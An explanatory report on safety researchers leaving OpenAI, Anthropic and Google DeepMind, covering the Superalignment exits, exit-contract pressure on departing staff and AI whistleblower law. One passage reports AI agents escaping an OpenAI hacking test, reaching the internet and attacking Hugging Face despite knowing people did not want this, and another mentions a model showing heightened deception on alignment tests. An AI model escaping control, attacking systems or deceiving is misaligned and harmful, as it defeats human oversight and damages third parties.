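# Departures and Public Resignations of Safety Researchers from Frontier AI Labs

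## What counts as a safety departure

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. Their safety researchers work mainly on finding out how these models could do harm and preventing it. Many of these researchers have left since 2024. Some said little in public, while others published essays or long threads on X accusing their company of neglecting the risks. A few were dismissed.

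A safety departure is the exit of any such person, for whatever reason, or of any other employee who publicly gives safety as the reason for leaving. The definition is wide and a little awkward because it combines a test of job title with a test of stated reason, and the two often give different results. But either test alone would leave out people whom any account of the subject has to mention.

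### What safety staff do

Safety staff are employees whose main work is alignment, testing for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, safety reporting or safety policy. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023 and disbanded in May 2024, worked on aligning systems more capable than people. Capability testers try to establish, before release, whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a weapon or break into a network by itself. Safeguards teams build the filters and monitoring meant to stop a released model from doing such things.

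Safety work also includes writing. With each major model, a lab publishes a safety report, often called a system card, on what it tested and found. David Robinson led that work at OpenAI. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he oversaw the reports for 12 model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. Policy staff draft rules of this kind and deal with governments.

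Safety jobs overlap a good deal. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems from 2024 to July 2026, oversaw alignment work, "rule-based rewards" (training signals that score a model's answers against written rules) and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

These people see risks before outsiders do mainly because they handle the models first. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who succeeded Heidecke, reportedly said that it did poorly on alignment tests and showed higher levels of deception. The people who ran those tests knew this before outsiders could. Labs also keep much of their information secret. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026, writes that some of the most closely guarded information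 at frontier labs concerns which base model descends from which, how well each one predicts text, and how fast that is improving (*A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, 2026, discussing a rare disclosure by OpenAI). Outsiders can probe a released model but have little way of telling how quickly the next one is progressing.

Researchers inside a lab can see problems early and still misjudge them. Zarkesh says he did not grasp the extent of his own motivated reasoning, which favoured his employer, until he had left. Closeness can presumably bias researchers in the other direction too, since people who study failures all day see a lot of them.

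### Four ways of leaving

A protest resignation means leaving a job and publicly giving disagreement with the employer's conduct as the reason. The standard example is Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment at OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his criticism of the company in May 2024. A later example is Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who quit in June 2026 after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. He gave his account in Turner (2026), *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

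In a quiet exit, the person leaves without publicly criticizing the employer. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and Leike's co-lead on Superalignment, left the same week as Leike and made no such criticism. Silence of this kind is weak evidence of what the person thinks, because it can reflect contentment, fatigue, or a signed agreement not to criticize the employer.

A dismissal is the company's decision. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes OpenAI fired him for raising safety concerns.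 The two sides disagree about the motive, but not about who ended the employment. In other cases, that is disputed too. When Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, left in December 2020, she said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

People also commonly leave to join or start a rival lab. Fortune (2024) traces Anthropic to two OpenAI executives who left in 2020 over concerns that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Leike also went to Anthropic, so his exit was both a protest and a move to a competitor. Motives in such cases are hard to judge because rivals usually pay well. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company* quotes Turner as writing that people in his field who leave for a competitor "usually rack up a huge bonus". He said he had not explored joining another lab and was unemployed.

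The four types overlap because they describe different aspects of a departure: who ended the job ("dismissal"), what the leaver said about it ("protest" and "quiet"), and where the person went next ("move to a rival"). A newspaper count that adds them together therefore mixes different kinds of information.

Some people fit none of the four cleanly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI, and he said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly. Josh Engels left DeepMind's AGI safety team in August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is hypothetical AI that outperforms people on most tasks. Engels said he left because of a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years. He also said that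 he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). An insider's public warning about the whole field is serious, but it is weak evidence about one employer, and classifying it as a protest against that employer would misstate what the person said. "General warning" is a fairer label. It also suits Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI about two months before Fortune (2025) reported his alarm about the race to AGI.

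### Job title or stated reason

Jacob Coxon's case shows why the choice of test matters. His resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 made headlines as a safety resignation, but he had not been on a safety team. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He worked specifically on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text (Sharma and Monalisa, *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*). He would be a leading example in a count based on stated reasons for leaving, but a count based on job title would exclude him.

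Heidecke is the opposite case. He held the most senior post in safety systems at OpenAI, and news of his departure came with news of a reorganisation, without any public accusation. He therefore belongs in a count based on job titles, but there is no public evidence for including him in one based on reasons for leaving.

Counting departures by job title gives a group whose size is known, at least to the company. That size is needed to calculate an attrition rate, the share of a group that leaves within a stated period. But titles depend on how a lab is organised, and labs reorganise. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice president for research and safety. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that it had placed them under a research lead. After such a change, a researcher could be harder to classify even if they were still working on the same problem.

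A second objection seems stronger. If the public cares about these departures because of what the people leaving have seen, then job titles are a poor guide to who has seen it. Coxon worked on the part of development where models gain their abilities. Zarkesh did research on training models to operate computers, then led a team that built research infrastructure. He left Anthropic partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off for the company's existence. Neither was on the safety staff, but both may have known things about the pace of progress that someone writing system cards did not.

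Counting by stated reason catches these two, but it favours leavers who are able and willing to talk. Somebody also has to decide which reasons are about safety. In one week of February 2026, Tech Brew (2026) covered the exits of Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig together. Sharma held a clear safety role as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and wrote that "the world is in peril", but he did not specify why he was leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* observed. Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to advertising in ChatGPT, given how much people confide in it, which is arguably a concern about privacy or business ethics.

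Google's military contracts raise the same difficulty. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* describes two departures in October 2026. Andreas Kirsch said that Google's oversight was not good enough to deploy AI safely in classified settings, which is a safety reason under any definition. Sofia Liguori said that the technology makes it easier "to escalate the brutality of war", an objection that would stand even if the models worked as intended. The wide definition covers her only if "safety" includes harm from a system's proper use. The list below includes her because Google's safeguards on military use were part of the same dispute, but a stricter list could reasonably leave her out.

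Joining the two tests leaves the total without a denominator, so one can list safety departures under the wide definition but cannot calculate a rate.

### Two events that leavers cite

One of the two episodes that recur in the leavers' accounts began on 17 November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to quit, Altman had his job back and three of the four directors who had removed him, including Sutskever, were off the board.

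The other dates from July 2026, when AI agents (systems that work through long tasks without human supervision) broke out of an OpenAI test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated with another nonprofit, Redwood Research, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. Pfeiffer and Huo write in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* that transcripts show the agents understood that people did not want them to do this and did it anyway.

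### The main departures, 2020 to December 2026

The dates below are exit dates, which can fall well before the public statement. Turner left in June 2026 and explained why in July; Zarkesh published his letter on 26 November, about three months after quitting. Fortune (2024) named the eight OpenAI researchers grouped under August 2024. Rosie Campbell cited a change in OpenAI's culture, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, which makes her exit a mild protest. Bilal Chughtai warned that progress may be outrunning alignment research, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*.

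| Left | Name | Lab | Role | Type of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Dario Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI | Executives and researchers | Left to found a rival, Anthropic |
| Dec 2020 | Timnit Gebru | Google | Co-lead, Ethical AI | Dismissal (her account); resignation (Google's) |
| Feb 2021 | Margaret Mitchell | Google | Co-lead, Ethical AI | Dismissal |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Google | Vice president and engineering fellow | General warning |
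| Apr 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | OpenAI | Researchers who had worked on alignment | Dismissal |
| Apr 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Governance researcher | Protest resignation |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Chief scientist; co-head, Superalignment | Quiet exit |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Co-head, Superalignment | Protest resignation; moved to Anthropic |
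| By Aug 2024 | Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov, John Schulman | OpenAI | Researchers; Schulman also a co-founder | Mostly quiet; Schulman moved to Anthropic |
| Oct 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Senior adviser, AGI readiness | General warning |
| Nov 2024 | Lilian Weng | OpenAI | Vice president, research and safety | Quiet exit |
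| Nov 2024 | Steven Adler | OpenAI | Safety researcher | General warning (Jan 2025) |
| Late 2024 | Rosie Campbell | OpenAI | Safety researcher | Protest resignation |
| End of 2025 | Andrea Vallone | OpenAI | Head of a safety research team | Moved to Anthropic |
| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Head, Safeguards Research | General warning |
| Feb 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Research scientist | Protest resignation (advertising) |
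| June 2026 | Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | Research scientist, safety | Protest resignation (Pentagon contract) |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI | Head of safety systems | Quiet exit |
| Aug 2026 | Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | Researcher, AGI safety | General warning; joined METR |
| Aug 2026 | Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic | Lead, research infrastructure team | Protest resignation (letter in Nov) |
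| Sept 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Pretraining researcher | Protest resignation |
| Sept 2026 | Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | Researcher | General warning |
| About 1 Oct 2026 | David Robinson | OpenAI | Lead, safety reports | Protest resignation |
| About 1 Oct 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang | OpenAI | Safety researchers | Dismissal |
| Oct 2026 | Andreas Kirsch | Google DeepMind | AI researcher | Protest resignation (military use) |
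| Oct 2026 | Sofia Liguori | Google DeepMind | Research engineer | Protest resignation (military use) |

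## The 2024 exits from OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted a little over ten months. By the end of August 2024, both of its leaders, several of its researchers and some colleagues from neighbouring teams had left the company.

### The July 2023 announcement

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that AI systems much smarter than people could arrive within the decade and that the company had no way of controlling one. The main alignment technique at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one, so Sutskever and Leike expected it to fail once models were much smarter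 than their raters.

Their plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast amount of computing power to work out how to align its successors. The team needed a way to train models on tasks that people cannot easily judge, partly by having AI systems help check other AI systems. It also meant to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027. Sutskever and Leike admitted that success was not guaranteed.

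OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured to date. The team's plan required compute as much as staff. The promise probably helped with hiring, since the same announcement invited machine-learning researchers to apply. Most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

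### Saunders and Kokotajlo

William Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024, after three years at OpenAI, where he had managed a four-person group that studied what the internal features of a language model do. He gave no public reason at first, and in May Gizmodo's *William Saunders* still described his reason as unclear. He later likened OpenAI to the Titanic on a podcast and said he had not wanted to be working there, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. On 17 September he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he and others who had resigned doubted OpenAI would be ready in time for AGI (Saunders 2024, *Written Testimony*). A count of protest resignations made in April 2024 would have missed his, so such counts depend partly on when they are made.

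Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, worked on governance and was not on the Superalignment team. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in the company's leaders and in whether they would handle AGI responsibly, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. He could say so partly because he had refused to sign the company's exit papers. By August he was speaking of a "betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022", according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). His complaint is hard to test because it was about how OpenAI's leaders would behave in the future, but it may still be a reasonable thing to resign over after watching those leaders closely for two years.

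The same spring OpenAI dismissed two researchers who had worked on alignment, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak.

Some of these people may already have differed from most of their colleagues in November 2023, when staff signed a letter demanding Sam Altman's return as chief executive. Quartz reported that about 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed, and named Leike, Aschenbrenner and Saunders when discussing departed employees who did not sign or were slow to. The fullest public copy had only 702 names, about 36 fewer than Quartz's count, so a name's absence from it does not show that the person refused to sign. Sutskever signed, although he had voted to remove Altman.

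### Two farewells in one week

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. In a post quoted by Metz (2024) in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was moving on to a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. Goldman and Kahn reported that he also said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". In reply, Altman called him "a dear friend". Jakub Pachocki, the research director, took over as chief scientist.

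The warm exchange left out the previous six months. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement and had no access to the Superalignment team's work and no part in directing it, which left the team with one working leader for half its existence.

Leike's first post, the same Tuesday, was only "I resigned", according to Fortune (2024). His last day was Thursday, and on Friday he explained why in a thread on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, until "we finally reached a ...", as quoted by Editor & Publisher. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that for some months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and at times "struggling for compute". He closed by asking the people who were staying to "act with the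 gravitas appropriate for what you're doing".

The two men had run the same team, but their posts described OpenAI very differently. Sutskever's later sworn testimony has made his farewell hard to take at face value. In a deposition on 1 October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, he confirmed that he had written a memo to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023 accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. He also conceded that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had not checked several of the claims with the people concerned. At the trial in May 2026 he testified that he had spent a year gathering evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).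 He put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion.

Sutskever's farewell may still have been sincere, since a person can think a chief executive dishonest and yet expect the company's research to turn out well. Even under oath, he gave a reason for leaving that had nothing to do with safety. CTech quotes him as saying that he had "a big new vision" which "felt more suitable for a new company", meaning Safe Superintelligence, the start-up he founded in 2024. His exit therefore counts as a quiet one. But his kind words are not good evidence that he endorsed OpenAI's leadership, although some readers of the two farewells in May 2024 might reasonably have taken them that way.

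### What became of the 20%

Most of Leike's complaint concerned culture and priorities, which outsiders can hardly measure. He also complained about compute, for which OpenAI had given a figure, but that figure is difficult to check.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more chips. If OpenAI's compute grew fivefold over the four years, for example, the promised amount would be 4% of the total at the end. Press reports were less clear about this. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", and its readers could easily have thought the promise covered a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have.

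The schedule was even less clear. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and the remaining 14% to 17% in the fourth. Depending on the schedule, OpenAI could have owed the team anything from almost nothing to the full 20% when it broke up.

OpenAI was also vague about who would receive the compute. In its announcement, it dedicated the compute to "this effort" in one sentence and to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" in another, and said that many teams would contribute. OpenAI could therefore argue that it never promised a fifth of the compute to the Superalignment team itself.

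Accounts of how much compute the team received are clearer, though they come from anonymous sources. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It instead used the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could apply for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but the sources said that senior staff routinely turned down the team's applications. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn's questions.

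In December 2023 the team published a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. When trained on the weaker model's answers, which were often wrong, the stronger model usually outperformed it. According to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five sources backed Leike's account and said that the compute shortage grew worse after the November 2023 fight over Altman. They also said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments about compute. One source disagreed about the timing and said the shortage had been there from the start. That would reflect worse on OpenAI, because it would mean the company was giving the team too little compute soon after the announcement. If the shortage came after November, it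 looks like a result of the power struggle, and the team might have done well under a leader with better standing.

All of this testimony warrants caution. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or vested equity (shares they had already earned), and readers cannot judge how close each was to the decisions. Researchers at AI labs nearly always want more chips than they get, and nobody has published how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests. Still, the refused flex requests seem to me stronger evidence than the missing 20%, because their significance does not depend on how one interprets the promise.

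OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment, and it did not immediately answer Quartz, which followed up the story. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had replied to Leike's thread with a post about their general approach to safety, but the passages Kahn quotes do not mention the 20%. On 1 August 2024, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as the commitment it had made the previous July.

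Altman's version is hard to reconcile with the original text. In July 2023 OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and tied the 20% to superintelligence alignment. Under Altman's version, tests and filters for products already on sale could count towards the total. His version is more generous in dropping the July 2023 baseline, but it makes the promise easier to meet with work that OpenAI would have needed to do anyway.

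The evidence strongly suggests that OpenAI's leaders did not treat the promise as binding on their budget, since they closed the team with more than three years of the commitment remaining. It does not quite prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because the wording allowed the company to leave nearly everything to the fourth year. OpenAI has not published a figure that would let outsiders check either version of the commitment.

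### Those who left in the following months

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice on 14 May 2024, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. She wrote on X the following week that she had decided independently, that she shared their concerns, and that she had others of her own. She wanted OpenAI to improve its decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and enforcement of its own policies. Her resignation was a mild protest, and its timing gives it some extra weight because she cannot have been following Leike's example. Colleagues do, however, share rumours and frustrations.

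John Schulman's departure is the hardest of the 2024 exits to fit into a single explanation. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over the scientific leadership of its alignment research when Leike left. In August he also resigned and joined Anthropic, where Leike already worked. He said that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research.

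Schulman's denial need not contradict Leike, who was describing the months before May. Conditions may have improved afterwards, possibly because of the bad publicity. Schulman may also have been more tactful about a company he had helped to found. But he volunteered the denial, so it is fair to count him among those who did not leave in protest, even though he moved to a rival to work on the same problem.

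Most of the other seven researchers on Fortune's August list left without making a public accusation, but the research lost many of the people working on it. Twelve people wrote the December 2023 paper on weak models supervising strong ones, and seven of them had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024. Sutskever, Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had resigned, and OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov.

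## What departing employees are allowed to say

Few of the researchers who left OpenAI before the middle of May 2024 publicly explained why, and the company's exit papers gave them a strong financial reason not to. OpenAI has since dropped the worst of those terms, and California now protects some AI employees who report dangers to the authorities. Neither change helps a former employee who wants to make confidential evidence public.

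### The contracts

A researcher who joins a lab signs a confidentiality agreement that forbids revealing the employer's secrets, even after the job ends. The agreement covers information but not opinions, so a former employee may call the company reckless but be unable to publish the memo or test result that would support the charge. Outsiders therefore tend to hear accusations without the evidence they need to check them. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign anything when he left OpenAI, wrote afterwards that he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. The boundary can be unclear even for current staff. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 for mishandling sensitive information asked the company, in a letter that Zvi quotes, to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

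When an employee leaves, the company may offer a general release, in which the employee gives up any legal claims against it, commonly in return for severance pay. The release may contain a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company even when the criticism is true. This goes much further than confidentiality, since a former employee could break the agreement by publicly agreeing with a critical newspaper article.

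Equity gives these papers their force. An employee of a listed company such as Google can sell vested shares on the stock market. OpenAI is private, and in 2024 its staff held "profit participation units", which are similar to shares. They could sell these units only in tender offers, which the company arranged from time to time. Many employees earned more in units than in salary. A researcher could own units worth millions on paper but depend on OpenAI for the chance to sell any of them.

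That dependence continues after an employee leaves. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up vested equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was "stressing about what's going to happen to it". Ho did not say that anyone had threatened him, but someone in his position has a reason to stay on good terms with a former employer.

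### The OpenAI exit papers

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike published his criticisms, Vox reported on the exit agreements OpenAI gave departing employees. According to *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), the agreements forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

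Five days later Vox published some of the documents, which show how OpenAI could do this. When employees joined, they accepted paperwork that required them to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested units. The paperwork did not say what else the release would contain, and few employees seem to have given the requirement much thought. When they left, OpenAI sent them a release that included the lifelong non-disparagement clause. All they got for signing was permission to keep units they had already earned.

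In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days instead of 60 to accept the offer, which left little time to find a lawyer. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative refused. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and added that OpenAI was doing things by the book. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, disagreed and called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

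Most people signed. After one who held out hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his units but might never have been able to sell them. OpenAI could carry out this second threat and still truthfully say in its defence that it had never taken away anyone's vested equity.

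Kokotajlo refused to sign. TIME puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, and he guessed that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. According to the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, he confirmed in May 2024 that he still had his vested equity. Piper's first article had reported that he had to surrender it, and people still often describe him as having given it up. Keeping the equity doesn't make his refusal less impressive, since he could not have known when he refused that OpenAI would back down.

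Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents make both statements hard to accept in full. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that holds OpenAI's employee equity. According to Vox, those papers let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and choose who could sell in a tender offer. Altman may have relied on his lawyers and not read every clause, but several separate clauses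 gave OpenAI power over equity that people had already earned, and all but a very inattentive reader would have noticed at least one. His claim that nobody ever lost units may well be correct, but it is a weak defence because the threat worked on most people without OpenAI having to carry it out.

By 23 May OpenAI had removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and said that it would never take away vested equity from people who had not signed. It had also released former employees from their existing promises not to disparage the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. These mutual agreements presumably went mostly to people senior enough to negotiate.

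The release was also less clear than it sounded. At least one former employee who received it still felt unable to mention it, because the original agreement had forbidden any acknowledgement that the agreement existed. This person asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission to talk and got it. Others may not have thought to ask, which is another reason to be careful about interpreting a former employee's silence. At that point, OpenAI had also not promised to keep its tender offers open to people who refused to sign or who criticised it. It said only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change.

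### The complaint to the SEC and Anthropic's agreements

Such contracts can also violate federal law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it. In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, that the company's agreements broke this rule. They alleged that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal regulators and had to waive government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The complaint raised a narrower issue than the Vox articles had, because upholding it in full would have made former staff freer to talk to regulators but not to criticise OpenAI in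 the press.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the clauses in June. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns about the company.

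McCandlish also said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. If so, the difference from OpenAI is large, because a person who turns down severance loses a payment the company had no duty to make, whereas OpenAI's departing employees stood to lose pay they had already earned. Still, Anthropic changed its practice only after the OpenAI affair, and some of its earlier agreements had been unclear about whether signatories could even mention them.

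### What Coxon gave up

The distinction between earned and unearned equity also matters for Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to the headline of Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he gave up his equity to leave. Coxon told Mills that he had worked there for four months and that equity starts to vest at six, so he gave up unvested shares that he would have begun to earn two months later. Mills does not give their value.

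Giving up the equity was still a sacrifice, and probably a large one for a researcher at so valuable a company. Unlike Kokotajlo, though, Coxon was not threatened with losing equity he already owned, and leaving without criticising Anthropic would not have saved his shares. The forgone equity is therefore evidence of how much he wanted to leave, but only weak evidence of any pressure to keep quiet. Coxon argued that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is fair as far as Anthropic goes, but he told Mills that he still holds equity in OpenAI, its main competitor.

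### California's SB 53

Whistleblower laws traditionally protect people who report lawbreaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this leaves out much of what worries AI researchers, since the signatories of the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter feared risks that were not yet illegal. When Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, it was press coverage that made the company back down.

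California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, narrows the gap partly by creating new legal duties for AI companies, which makes more misconduct reportable under the state's ordinary whistleblower law. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about such risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Any employee can report a breach of these duties to a government agency, for instance if they believe a system card misled the public about catastrophic risk.

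The other change protects reports of dangers that break no law. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or enforce a contract that prevents such a report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

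The protection covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that courts could read this to include anyone who works on information security, or only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophic risk. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably would not have been covered. Contractors are not covered either, although labs often hire them to test models.

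The danger must also threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not count. Lawful activity of the federal government is also excluded, which rules out most objections to military contracts of the kind that led researchers to leave Google DeepMind. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents escaped control, but there is no public sign of harm anywhere near these thresholds. An employee who wanted to warn the state beforehand would have needed reasonable cause to expect something far worse.

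To be protected, a warning must also go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. The law does not explicitly protect disclosure to the press or on X, even when the danger is imminent. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel, send its users monthly updates, and report complaints to their directors every quarter. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could often work out who had complained, because so few people are allowed to use the channel. It also doubts that an outside report would lead to much, since the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when no law has been broken. The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for these companies, though an employee can also sue for damages.

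At first the law also covered few companies. It applies to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, and its heavier duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, according to the institute, the only publicly known developers over the first threshold were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI met both. That list has presumably grown as labs have trained larger models.

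### The federal bill

No federal law yet specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with bipartisan support. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

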